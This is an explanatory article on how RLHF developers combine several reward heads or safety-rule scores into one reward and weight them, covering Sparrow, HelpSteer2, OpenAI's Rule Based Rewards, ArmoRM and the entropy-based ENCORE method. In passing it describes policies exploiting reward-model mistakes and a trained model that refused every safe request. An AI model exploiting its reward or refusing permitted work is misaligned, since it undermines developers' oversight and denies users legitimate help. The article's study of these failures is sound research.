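# Combining several reward heads or safety rules into one reward, and weighting them by reliability

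## How do several rules become one reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. People, or another model in their place, judge a sample of responses. Developers use those judgments to fit a reward model, which can score any new response, and then train the language model to earn high scores. The language model being trained is called the policy.

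The reward often combines several scores. Each score rates the response by one rule, a written standard such as "does not reveal private data", and a formula turns the scores into a single number. Somebody has to decide how much each rule counts. One proposal is to give more weight to rules, raters or judging models that seem reliable. Whether that works depends on what "reliable" means and where in the process the weights are applied.

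### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models start from preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt with a label recording which one an annotator (the person rating them) preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from the public PRISM dataset. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking for recent changes, and the annotator picks this second answer. Developers like comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

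A pair has a winner but no score. To get from winners to scores, developers normally use the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, which assumes that every response has a hidden reward r. The probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B is then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

If A and B have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A's chance rises to 73% if its reward is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so the zero point is arbitrary and adding ten to every reward changes nothing. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible.

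The reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer, the reward head. The language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers (4,096 in LLaMA 7B), and the head multiplies each number by a learned coefficient and adds up the results. A developer can attach several heads to the same list, one for each rule. Rule heads often learn from scores rather than from pairs. Annotators, or a judge (a language model that rates responses in place of a person), score single responses under each rule, and training reduces the squared difference between those scores and the head's output. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) combines both kinds of head, training one on pairs and the others on scores.

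### The weighted sum

The usual way to combine the heads is a weighted sum:

r = Σ w_k r_k

Here r_k is the response's score under rule k and w_k is the rule's nominal weight. The weights are usually positive and add up to 1. If each head is linear, as described above, then their weighted sum is also linear, so a single head could express the same combined reward. Keeping the heads separate lets the developer see the score under each rule and change the weights without retraining the heads.

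Suppose a user writes, "Sam in our office has measles. Write a message telling everyone what to do." Answer A names Sam, gives the date of the diagnosis, and correctly tells colleagues to check their vaccination records, watch for symptoms for three weeks, and phone before seeing a doctor. Answer B mentions only "a colleague" and recommends vitamins and rest. Three rules apply, closely paraphrased from *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The response should respect personal privacy, avoid derogatory language, and follow verified public health guidelines. The scores below are invented.

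| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Toxicity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Health advice | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Reward with equal weights | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Reward with weights 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.54 |

B wins narrowly when the rules have equal weights, but A wins easily when most of the weight is on health advice, even though the scores are the same. A's lead is 0.6 times the health weight minus 0.7 times the privacy weight, so A overtakes B once the health weight is about a sixth larger than the privacy weight. The toxicity rule can't affect which answer wins at any weight, because the two answers tie on it.

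A weighted sum also lets high scores on some rules make up for violating another. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes measuring this with "failure score retention", the largest share of the total that a response can keep after failing one essential criterion and meeting all the others. With equal weights on the three rules here, a response that scores zero on privacy and is otherwise perfect keeps two thirds of the reward. With a privacy weight of 0.2, it keeps 80%.

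### Training on the sum

Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. A reward model is only an approximation, however, and if training pushes too hard the policy drifts towards responses that exploit its mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward over prompts x and responses y. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the response probabilities of the policy π have moved from those of the starting model π_ref, and λ sets the price of moving. The objective has an exact solution, in which the probability of each response is proportional to

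π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ).

So the size of a lead matters as well as its direction. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write A and B, and λ is 0.1. The ideal policy then writes B about 1.4 times as often as A with equal weights, but A about nine times as often as B with the health-heavy weights. Doubling every weight has the same effect as halving λ, which is one reason to make the weights add up to a fixed total.

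In practice, developers approach this solution step by step, using an algorithm that samples responses and adjusts the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a popular one, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses, 64 in that paper. The algorithm calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. The penalty for drift is applied separately.

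Each answer is compared with the rest of its group, so a change of weights can make training discourage an answer it would otherwise encourage. For example, the measles prompt might have two more answers, C and D. C keeps Sam anonymous, gives the correct advice and scores 0.9 on every rule, which ranks it first with either set of weights. D names Sam, mocks him and recommends a home remedy, and it scores 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. With equal weights, B's advantage is +0.25, so training makes answers like B more common, but with the health-heavy weights it is −0.30, so training makes them rarer.

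Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the reward differences within a group. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a group of two, the better response always gets about +0.71 and the worse one −0.71, whether their rewards are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. If the group held only A and B, B's lead of 0.03 under equal weights would push the policy as hard as A's lead of 0.22 under the other weights. Some versions of the algorithm leave out the division.

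### Where a reliability weight can enter

There are three places to put a reliability weight: on the annotator's label, on the rule's score, and on the training example.

For labels, the survey by Liu and colleagues describes a common extension of Bradley–Terry, in which each annotator has a reliability parameter β:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B))

An annotator with β = 0 chooses at random. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, an annotator with β = 0.5 picks A 62% of the time and one with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time. When developers fit the reward model, a label from the less reliable annotator therefore provides less information about the rewards and changes them less. Each annotator has their own weight, which in the simplest version is the same for every prompt. The survey calls this restrictive because someone may judge medical answers carefully but code poorly.

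A weight on the rule's score acts later, inside the sum. *RAR²* (2026), from Tencent's Hunyuan team and several universities, keeps an importance weight w_k for each rule and multiplies it by a gate m_k, which is 1 if repeated judgments under the rule look trustworthy and 0 if they do not:

r = Σ w_k m_k r_k / Σ w_k m_k

Suppose the judge scores privacy inconsistently and the gate closes on that rule. Under equal weights, the measles answers now score 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, so A wins even though nobody decided that privacy matters less. *RAR²* lets developers prevent this by protecting a rule for normative reasons, which keeps the gate open regardless of how the judge behaves.

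The third option attaches the weight to a single training example, whoever labelled it. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does this for direct preference optimization, a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Each pair i gets a weight w_i between 0 and 1, the probability that its label passes on the true preference and not the opposite:

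P(label) = w_i p⁺ + (1 − w_i) p⁻

Here p⁺ is the probability that the true preference matches the label, and p⁻ is 1 − p⁺. The pair counts in full when w_i = 1 and carries no information when w_i = 1/2. When w_i is below 1/2, training treats the label as reversed.

It matters where a weight is applied. Weights on labels and examples correct for noise, and are meant to give a more accurate estimate of the reward that these models assume all annotators share. A weight on a rule's score changes the reward itself, so it can conflict with the developer's view of what is important.

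### Importance, accuracy and agreement

Much of the literature uses the same weighted sum, but the meaning of the weights w varies. In *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, October 2026), the weights stand for the importance of each criterion. In the paper's example, equal weights let a response with the wrong capital of France beat the correct one because the wrong response has a heading and a friendly closing. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, October 2026), which shares several authors with the first paper, uses the same formula, but its weights stand for the certainty of each judgment. In its example, an anxious user asks for help with an interview. The judge wrongly credits a curt answer with an empathetic tone, so the curt answer scores four criteria out of five and beats a warm answer that scores three.

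Tone should decide the second case, but it is also the criterion the judge assesses worst. Its weight should therefore go up if weights reflect importance, and down if they reflect certainty. Lowering the weight reduces the effect of the judge's error but doesn't produce the right verdict, because even with the tone criterion removed, the two answers tie at three out of four.

Other papers blur importance and reliability in their wording. Li and colleagues, who weight rules by rating entropy (how evenly a rule's scores spread over the possible values), write that their weights reveal the "relative importance and reliability" of safety rules. A single weight cannot show both, because a weight of 0.1 could belong to a vital rule that the judge scores badly or to a trivial one that it scores perfectly, and the two cases need opposite fixes.

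It is cleaner to ask separately how important the rule is, how accurately raters apply it, and how much people agree about it. Each question needs different evidence. Importance is a matter of priorities, and developers can ask people about it before any response exists. *The Hitchhikers Guide*, for instance, treats a rubric's weights as a claim to test against an expert panel's ranking. Measuring accuracy requires actual responses and a trusted reference to compare the ratings with. Measuring agreement requires only two raters and the same responses. That makes agreement by far the easiest of the three to measure, which is probably why it is so often used in place of the other two.

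Knowing how important each rule is does not settle what number to multiply its reward by. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) used a benchmark's official importance weights directly in the sum. Compared with equal weights, they lowered the benchmark's Exact score in four of ten settings and left it unchanged in two. Weights learned from data raised it in nine of the ten, but learning them requires labels.

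A criterion's importance does not reliably predict how well judges agree on it, either. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two judge models' verdicts on 931 criteria, applied to the output of three AI research tools. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.48 for "nice-to-have" criteria, 0.57 for supporting ones and 0.53 for core ones. For one of the tools, Gemini DeepResearch, kappa fell steadily as importance rose, from 0.42 to 0.31.

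The gap between agreement and accuracy can be much wider. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judge models score 300 responses three times each. One gave the same score all three times for 97% of the responses, and the other for 92%. Their scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine human annotators, who agreed with each other almost perfectly. Both models are old and weak by current standards, so the size of the gap may not carry over to better judges.

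Agreement between people is also an unreliable basis for weighting their ratings. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) examines 1,600 summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated for qualities such as coherence and relevance. Each panel was consistent. On coherence, the reliability of the panel's average rating, on a scale up to 1, was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers. But the correlation between the two panels' averages was at most 0.07 on any quality. Weighting raters by agreement with their own panel would therefore give both panels about equal weight, even though their ratings would produce two almost unrelated rewards. The paper does not identify the cause, and the panels worked under different conditions, since the experts had a second round in which they could see each other's first scores.

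## How have developers set the weights?

The simplest method is to give every rule the same weight. Developers have also searched for the weights that score best on a benchmark, fitted weights to ranked examples, and trained networks that compute new weights for each prompt. These methods need different labels, and some produce weights that are hard to interpret.

### Equal weights

DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow is an early example (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). The researchers gave Sparrow 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". They showed raters one rule at a time, asked them to talk Sparrow into breaking it, and then asked whether Sparrow had done so. This produced 14,576 dialogues, each labelled for one or more rules. One reward model learned from these labels to estimate the probability that Sparrow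 had followed a given rule. Other reward models learned to predict which responses people preferred, using comparisons between responses.

Training then used the reward

r = r̃_pref + (1/n) Σ r̃_k − penalties for length and bad formatting

where n is the number of rules. The tildes mean that DeepMind first rescaled the scores by their running mean and standard deviation, because the preference and rule models have different output ranges. With 23 rules in the sum, each has 1/23 of the nominal weight of the preference score.

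Anyone can read these weights off the formula, and nobody has to justify 23 separate numbers. But equal weighting is still a choice, and it gives the rules against threats and needless repetition the same weight. The weights also don't account for how well raters measured each rule. The rule against claiming feelings or opinions had 4,302 ratings, while the rule against sexual aggression had 284. Agreement between raters also varied by rule and was low for subtle ones, such as the rule against microaggressions.

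Training on the preference score alone made Sparrow more popular with raters but also more likely to break rules. Adding the rule scores reduced the violations, and the final system broke the targeted rule in 8% of the conversations where raters tried to make it do so.

But training did not help with five of the rules, which covered stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest several causes, including a shortage of data on these rules and web searches that turned up support for bad answers. The shortage can't fully explain the result, because the sexual aggression rule had the fewest ratings and isn't among the five. Glaese and colleagues also point out that many of the people who supplied the preference labels had never worked with the rules, so they may have picked rule-breaking responses without knowing it. If so, the weights make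 the problem worse, because the preference score has 23 times the weight of a single rule and will usually outweigh it.

### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Sparrow's formula fixes in advance how much helpfulness can make up for a broken rule. PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University, has separate labels for helpfulness and harm, so developers can make that decision later. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) labelled 265,000 question-and-answer pairs with 19 harm categories and three levels of severity. A person can recover from minor harm without outside help, moderate harm requires professionals or the government to step in, and severe harm affects whole groups and takes national or international resources to repair.

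Ji and colleagues used their severity labels to train a moderation model that flags harmful exchanges, not to weight the reward. To train the policy, they used a cost model trained on simpler labels, which record which of two responses is more harmful and whether each one is harmful at all. The cost model scores harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below zero. A second model scores helpfulness, and the training algorithm adjusts the weight given to harm during training.

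They compared this with asking annotators to weigh helpfulness against harm and pick one overall winner. A policy based on Llama 2 and trained with the separate labels beat its starting model in 87.4% of comparisons on helpfulness and 94.0% on harmlessness. The policy trained with the overall labels won 84.3% and 88.6%. The two policies were trained with different algorithms, so the labels may not account for all of the difference.

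The 19 categories overlap, so a weighted sum of them would count some harms more than once. One response in the dataset explains how to bribe an official without leaving evidence, and it is labelled as privacy violation, economic crime and white-collar crime. Equal weights would penalise it three times, but would penalise an equally harmful response only once if it fits a single category. Economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55 across the dataset, so this would happen often.

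Weighting by severity would need accurate severity labels for new responses, which are hard to get. The moderation model correctly identified 64% of the severe cases and 47% of the minor ones. The human labels look more dependable, since crowdworkers agreed with the researchers 83.8% of the time. But the annotators could see GPT-4's suggested labels while they worked, which probably raised their agreement with one another.

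### Searching for the best weights

NVIDIA used a benchmark to choose its weights. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected two responses to each of 10,681 prompts. At least three annotators scored every response from 0 to 4 on five attributes, and the team trained a reward model with five heads to predict the scores. The team then searched for the weights that best separated good responses from bad ones on RewardBench, a public test for reward models. Each of its 2,985 tasks has a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and a reward model passes if it scores the better response higher.

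The table shows the weights for the version built on Llama 3 70B. Agreement is a form of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Attribute | Agreement at first | Agreement in the final dataset | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
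| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.55 | −0.40 |

One example in the annotators' guidelines asks whether a paragraph about an Ed Sheeran song contains any religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" gets 4 each for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 0 for complexity and verbosity, for a weighted total of 7.6. A full-sentence answer with the same meaning gets 3, 4, 4, 1 and 2, for a total of 6.7. Without complexity and verbosity it would have scored 6.95, so including them widens the gap slightly. NVIDIA left those two attributes out when it trained policies on the weighted sum.

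These weights are hard to interpret, apart from the negative weight on verbosity, which clearly counteracts a bias towards long answers. Helpfulness and correctness scores have a correlation of 0.94, so the search could have shifted weight between them with little effect on which response wins. Complexity gets more weight than coherence, which probably reflects the particular pairs in RewardBench more than users' needs.

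The search did not use the agreement figures, and they would be an awkward basis for weights. Agreement rose partly because NVIDIA clarified its guidelines, but also because it discarded ratings that disagreed. It collected up to five ratings per response and kept the three that were closest together. It also dropped annotators who often disagreed with the others, and prompts where the helpfulness scores for a response were more than two points apart. In total, it discarded about half of the annotations. The final 0.79 measures agreement only among the ratings it kept, and people in general may agree much less about what is helpful. Wang, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that some of the disagreement may have come from individual preferences rather than mistakes.

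A more basic problem is that the team reported its results on the same benchmark it used to tune the weights. The Llama version scored 88.8% on RewardBench and a larger one scored 92.0%, the best result at the time. Tuning on the test makes a model look better than it would on new data. The effect is probably small here, because five weights can't memorise thousands of pairs, but it's still unfair to competitors that did not tune on the benchmark. NVIDIA could have avoided the problem by searching for weights on half of the tasks and reporting accuracy on the other half.

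A good benchmark score also doesn't guarantee a better policy. When NVIDIA trained a model on the weighted sum with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, its score on MT Bench, a test of conversation, rose from 7.96 to 8.13 out of 10. But its score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, fell from 0.60 to 0.56. The team suspects that the training prompts had too few multiple-choice questions, the format TruthfulQA uses.

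The later paper *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses the same data without settling on one set of weights. It treats different combinations of the HelpSteer2 attributes as different targets and tests how well a model can adapt to each.

### Fitting the weights to ranked examples

OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards fit the weights to examples made for the purpose. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, began with a written policy on which requests a chatbot should refuse and how. They broke it down into yes-or-no statements about a response, such as whether it contains a short apology or criticises the user. A judge estimates the probability φ_i that each statement is true, and the total reward is

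r = r_help + Σ w_i φ_i

where r_help comes from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness.

To fit the weights w_i, OpenAI needed responses of known quality. It took about 6,700 prompts and had a model write four responses to each. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, these might be a perfect refusal, two refusals with faults such as moralising, and an answer with the forbidden content. The written policy determines the ranking, so no human has to label these responses. The fitting procedure then minimises the average over all ranked pairs of

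max(0, 1 + r(worse) − r(better)).

The loss is zero once the better response's reward is at least 1 higher than the other's. Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts for each type of request are enough. Humans labelled only 518 responses, which the team used to improve the judge's instructions.

A fitted weight depends on the helpfulness model as well as on the rule. Suppose that a perfect refusal gets a helpfulness score of 1.0 and a forbidden answer gets 2.5, and that the only statement in the sum is "contains forbidden content". Its weight must be −2.5 or lower to put the refusal ahead by 1. If another helpfulness model gave the forbidden answer 0.5, a weight of −0.5 would be enough. The first weight is five times the second, though the rule is equally important in both cases, so these weights can't be read as a list of priorities. A developer who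 replaces the helpfulness model should fit them again. An apology can also affect the total through more than one weight, because the sum includes features for whole classes of response, such as "ideal", which OpenAI calculates from the same probabilities as the individual statements.

OpenAI's researchers compared three models on 353 prompts without knowing which model had written which response. The model trained with Rule Based Rewards avoided disallowed content 97.3% of the time and complied with 97.0% of the safe requests. On the same two measures, a model trained on human safety labels scored 100% and 84.7%, and one trained only for helpfulness scored 93.6% and 98.1%. OpenAI's headline figure is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two percentages. The model trained with Rule Based Rewards scored highest at 97.1, compared with 91.7 for the human-label model and 95.8 for the helpfulness-only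 model. The F1 score counts the two kinds of failure as equally bad, which is another choice of weights. A developer who cared mainly about avoiding disallowed content would pick the model trained on human labels.

The first model trained on the human labels refused every safe request in the test, because the annotators had supplied too few examples of bad refusals. OpenAI added more of these examples before making the comparison.

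The team also tried setting the weights by hand. They gave an ideal response 1, an acceptable one with flaws in its style 1/3, an unacceptable or illogical one −1/3, and one with disallowed content −1. Then they repeated the experiment with all of these numbers multiplied by ten. The results below are for a smaller model and come from automatic grading. (The paper's appendix appears to swap the headings for disallowed content and compliance, which as printed contradict its text, so the table follows the text.)

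| Training | No disallowed content | Complies with safe requests | Refuses in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Hand-set weights times ten | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Human safety labels | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% |

Multiplying all the rule weights by ten leaves the balance between the rules unchanged but makes them count for more against the helpfulness score. That alone raised the share of well-written refusals from 3% to 68%. The hand-set weights were not obviously worse than the fitted ones, because they produced a more cautious model, which somebody could reasonably prefer. Fitting the weights makes the reward reproduce a ranking, but people still decide what that ranking should be.

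The method also depends on the judge's accuracy. OpenAI's largest judge assessed the statements correctly 94% of the time on the human-labelled set, and its smallest only 44%. Policies trained with smaller judges refused more safe requests. Today's judges are much stronger, but a developer still has to check them against human labels on its own rules.

### Different weights for each prompt

A fixed weight can be too high for one prompt and too low for another. Safety should count for a lot when somebody asks about poisons, but it hardly matters when they ask for help with algebra. The reward model ArmoRM therefore has a gating network, a small neural network that takes the prompt and produces a weight for each objective. The weights are never negative and always add up to 1. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*,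 first trained 19 heads for objectives such as honesty, safety and verbosity, using ratings from eight datasets. They then froze the heads and trained the gating network on ten datasets of preference pairs, using the Bradley–Terry model.

That rules out the negative weight on verbosity that NVIDIA used, and most of the 19 scores tend to rise with length. ArmoRM corrects for this by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others before the gate's weights g_k(x) apply:

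r = Σ g_k(x) (r_k − λ_k r_verbosity)

The team chose each λ_k so that the corrected score has no correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated responses. If λ is 0.3 for helpfulness, a response that scores two points higher on verbosity needs to score 0.6 higher on helpfulness to get the same corrected score. Across all the heads, the correction subtracts Σ g_k(x) λ_k times the verbosity score from the combined reward. Verbosity therefore has a negative weight, which changes with the prompt and isn't one of the gate's outputs. The correction also depends on UltraFeedback, and it may penalise good answers for their length on prompts that need long answers.

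ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry reward model it was built on. With only 8 billion parameters, it nearly matched NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model. Most of the gain came from reasoning (86.4 to 97.3) and difficult chat prompts (65.1 to 76.8), while the score on ordinary chat fell slightly. It is unclear how much the gate helped, because ArmoRM was also trained on a lot of extra data. A fairer test would compare it with the same 19 heads under fixed weights.

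Wang, Xiong and colleagues present the model as interpretable, and it is in the sense that a developer can print the 19 weights for any prompt. But the weights are different for every prompt, so nobody can review them all in advance. The gate learns only from which response won, so it will put weight on whatever predicts the winner. A dangerous request that looks like a chemistry exercise might well get the weights for chemistry exercises.

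*reward-lens* (2026) measured how far through a reward model's layers a preference between two responses takes shape. In Skywork, which has a single head, this consistently happened about 90% of the way through. In ArmoRM it happened earlier on average and varied much more from pair to pair, which the paper attributes to the model's multiple heads and gate. The paper also found that the typical gap between the rewards for two responses was 4 to 10 points in Skywork and 0.02 to 0.10 in ArmoRM, so a developer who added the two models' rewards without rescaling them would in effect be using Skywork alone.

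Some later researchers have used ArmoRM's heads without its gate. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trained policies on mixtures of equally weighted pairs of objectives, then tested them on five objectives, including three not used in training.

### Choosing rules for each pair

A gate still has to score every rule. With a hundred rules that becomes expensive, and most of them have nothing to do with any given prompt. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, had GPT-4 write 400 safety rules and kept the 100 that overlapped least. For each prompt and pair of responses, their method picks five rules, gives each a weight of 1/5, and ignores the other 95. It chooses the five with the highest values of

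|r_k(A) − r_k(B)| + γ · sim(x, k)

The first part of the formula is the gap between the two responses' scores under rule k. The second part measures how similar the rule's text is to the prompt, and γ sets the weight of that similarity. The response with the higher average score over the five selected rules is labeled as preferred. A judge supplies the scores, so the method needs no human preference labels. To avoid scoring responses under all 100 rules every time, the team trained a classifier, the Rule Adapter, to predict which five rules the formula would select.

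They labelled a dataset in this way and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the labels. In January 2025 it had the highest safety score on RewardBench, ahead of more than 160 other models. Newer models have come out since then, and a high rank on one benchmark is weak evidence of which part of the method was responsible.

The team also proves that picking the largest gaps maximises the information that the chosen rules carry about the true preference. This can only hold if a larger gap makes a rule more likely to be right. But a gap may also be large because the judge made a mistake, and picking the five largest out of 100 tends to select such mistakes. Dropping small gaps can also reverse the result. Suppose that five rules favour A by 0.2 each and twenty favour B by 0.1 each, and all are equally relevant. The full sum favours B by 1.0, but the method keeps only the five rules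 that favour A, so it chooses A.

The formula doesn't account for importance, so a trivial rule can displace a vital one if the responses differ more on it. The gap is measured on a single pair of responses, whereas a method called ENCORE uses rating entropy, which describes a rule's scores over a whole dataset. A developer can see which five rules decided each label, but the final reward model gives only one score, so the rules are no longer visible when a policy trains on it.

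### Writing new rules for each prompt

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate rubric for each question instead of a shared list of rules. A language model writes the rubric, a list of criteria that a good response should meet, from a reference answer. Each criterion has a weight and belongs to one of four categories: essential, important, optional, or pitfall (a common mistake). The method needs a reference answer for each question, but nobody has to compare responses.

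A judge can then use the rubric in two ways. It can check the criteria one by one, in which case the reward is the weighted share that the response meets:

r = Σ w_k c_k / Σ w_k, where c_k is 1 if the response meets criterion k and 0 if not.

The judge can also take in the whole rubric at once and return a single score. The weights are written down in both cases, but only the formula guarantees that they have the intended effect. With a single score, nobody knows how closely the judge followed the weights.

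The instructions for writing rubrics define an essential criterion as one whose omission "invalidates the response". Like any weighted sum, though, the formula can still give most of the reward to a response that fails one, as with the privacy rule in the measles example. A judge that scores everything at once could give that response zero, but might not.

Writing new rules for each message also means that a safety rule applies only if the rubric includes it. The rubric for the measles message might list vaccination records and symptoms but leave out Sam's privacy, which in effect gives privacy a weight of zero. A developer would have to read that rubric to notice. When a safety requirement must always hold, it makes sense to add it to every rubric as a fixed rule.

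Rubrics have since spread to tasks where a program can check the final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes one project that used automatic checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. This combination got better results than either method alone. The survey also describes a project that used rubrics to penalise false steps in mathematical reasoning, which a check of the final answer would have missed.

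## How does weighting by rating entropy work, and what did the tests show?

Developers can also calculate the weights from a judge's scores, without tuning on a benchmark or training a second network. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a rule was usually worse at picking the response people preferred when the judge's scores under that rule were spread over many values. Their method, *ENCORE* (short for "entropy-penalized compositional rewarding"), gives such rules less weight. The paper is the published version of the 2025 preprint that supplied the three measles rules.

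### From ratings to weights

The team started from the 100 rules in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules*, which has some of the same authors, and used GPT-4 to help pick the ten most important and representative ones. One of the ten is that a response should not stereotype people by race, gender or sexual orientation.

The responses came from two public datasets of human preferences, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF. Together they supplied about 70,000 preference pairs, a collection called HH-PKU. The judge, Llama3-70B-Instruct, rated one conversation against one rule at a time, on a scale from 0 to 1. With two responses per pair and ten rules, that makes about 1.4 million ratings.

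The team used these ratings to train a reward model with 8 billion parameters and ten heads, one for each rule. (The loss printed in the paper compares the combined reward with the list of ten scores. That is presumably a slip, since the text describes fitting each rule's score.) They then used the same ratings to calculate each rule's entropy:

H_k = − Σ p_k(v) ln p_k(v)

Here p_k(v) is the share of all responses that got the score v under rule k. If the judge gives 1.0 to 80% of responses, 0.8 to 10% and 0.2 to the other 10%, the entropy is 0.64. If it uses five different scores equally often, the entropy is 1.61. The weights are

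w_k = exp(−H_k / τ) / Σ exp(−H_j / τ)

where the sum runs over all the rules, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. The number τ, called the temperature, controls how strongly the formula penalises entropy. The default is 2, and the paper gives no reason for that value.

H_k measures how widely a single judge spreads its scores over the whole dataset. It does not measure disagreement between annotators, because no annotator gives these scores. If a joke offends half of its readers and the judge gives it 0.9 under the discrimination rule, only the 0.9 goes into the entropy. H_k also doesn't measure whether the judge would give the same response the same score twice. The team used the human labels in the two datasets only to check how well each rule predicted people's choices, not to set the weights.

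*No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) interprets entropy in the opposite way. It calculates the entropy of each juror's scores and takes a higher value to mean that the juror makes finer distinctions.

### How far the weights can move

Three rules with entropies of 0.8, 1.4 and 2.0 would get these weights:

| Entropy | Weight at τ = 2 | Weight at τ = 0.5 |
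|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| 1.4 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 2.0 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

A very high temperature makes the weights equal, and a temperature close to zero gives nearly everything to the rule with the lowest entropy.

Suppose these are the entropies of the toxicity, privacy and health rules in the measles example. At τ = 2, answer B, which protects Sam but recommends vitamins, beats answer A by 0.76 to 0.67. If privacy and health swap entropies, A wins by 0.73 to 0.71. A wins whenever the health rule's entropy is more than 0.31 below the privacy rule's. The entropies depend on how the judge scored tens of thousands of other responses, so the winner can change even if the message, the two answers' scores and the importance of the rules stay the same. The largest weight goes to the toxicity rule, on which A and B tie.

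The formula also limits how unequal the weights can get. If the judge uses m different scores, the entropy ranges from zero, when every response gets the same score, to ln m, when the judge uses all the scores equally often. So no weight can be more than m^(1/τ) times another. For a judge that scores in steps of 0.1, and so has eleven possible scores, this limit is 3.3 at τ = 2 and 121 at τ = 0.5. With ten rules and eleven scores, no rule can get more than 27% of the total weight at the default τ = 2, so ENCORE's default weighting is fairly close to equal weighting.

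The paper doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, which anyone reimplementing the method would need to check. These figures use natural logarithms. Measuring entropy in bits makes every H_k about 1.44 times as large, which has the same effect as lowering τ from 2 to about 1.4.

### The correlation between entropy and accuracy

The case for the method depends on a correlation between the entropy of a rule's scores and the rule's accuracy, meaning the share of pairs in which the response that people preferred got the higher score. The team calculated both for each rule and checked whether rules with higher entropy had lower accuracy. They also tried a version of entropy for continuous scores, which first smooths the ratings into a curve.

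| Responses | Judge | Rules | Correlation | Correlation with smoothed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Llama3-70B | 10 | −0.84 | −0.66 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama3-70B | 10 | −0.96 | −0.76 |
| Both combined | Llama3-70B | 10 | −0.93 | −0.76 |
| HH-RLHF, all 170,000 examples | Llama3-8B | 10 | −0.94 | −0.93 |
| HH-RLHF, all 170,000 examples | Llama3-8B | 20 | −0.89 | −0.77 |

(An appendix to the preprint gives −0.87 instead of −0.84 for the first row.)

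The correlations are strong, and they hold with a smaller judge and ten more rules. The smoothed version does worse, probably because smoothing adds values the judge never gave. The judge returned only a limited set of values, even though its instructions allowed any number between 0 and 1.

But the table contains less evidence than it seems to. The third row pools the data from the first two, and both judges belong to the same family of models. Each correlation has only one data point per rule, however many responses the judge rated. With ten rules, a 95% confidence interval around −0.84 runs from about −0.96 to −0.45. Even that interval is calculated as if the rules were independent draws, although GPT-4 helped choose them and they all deal with safety.

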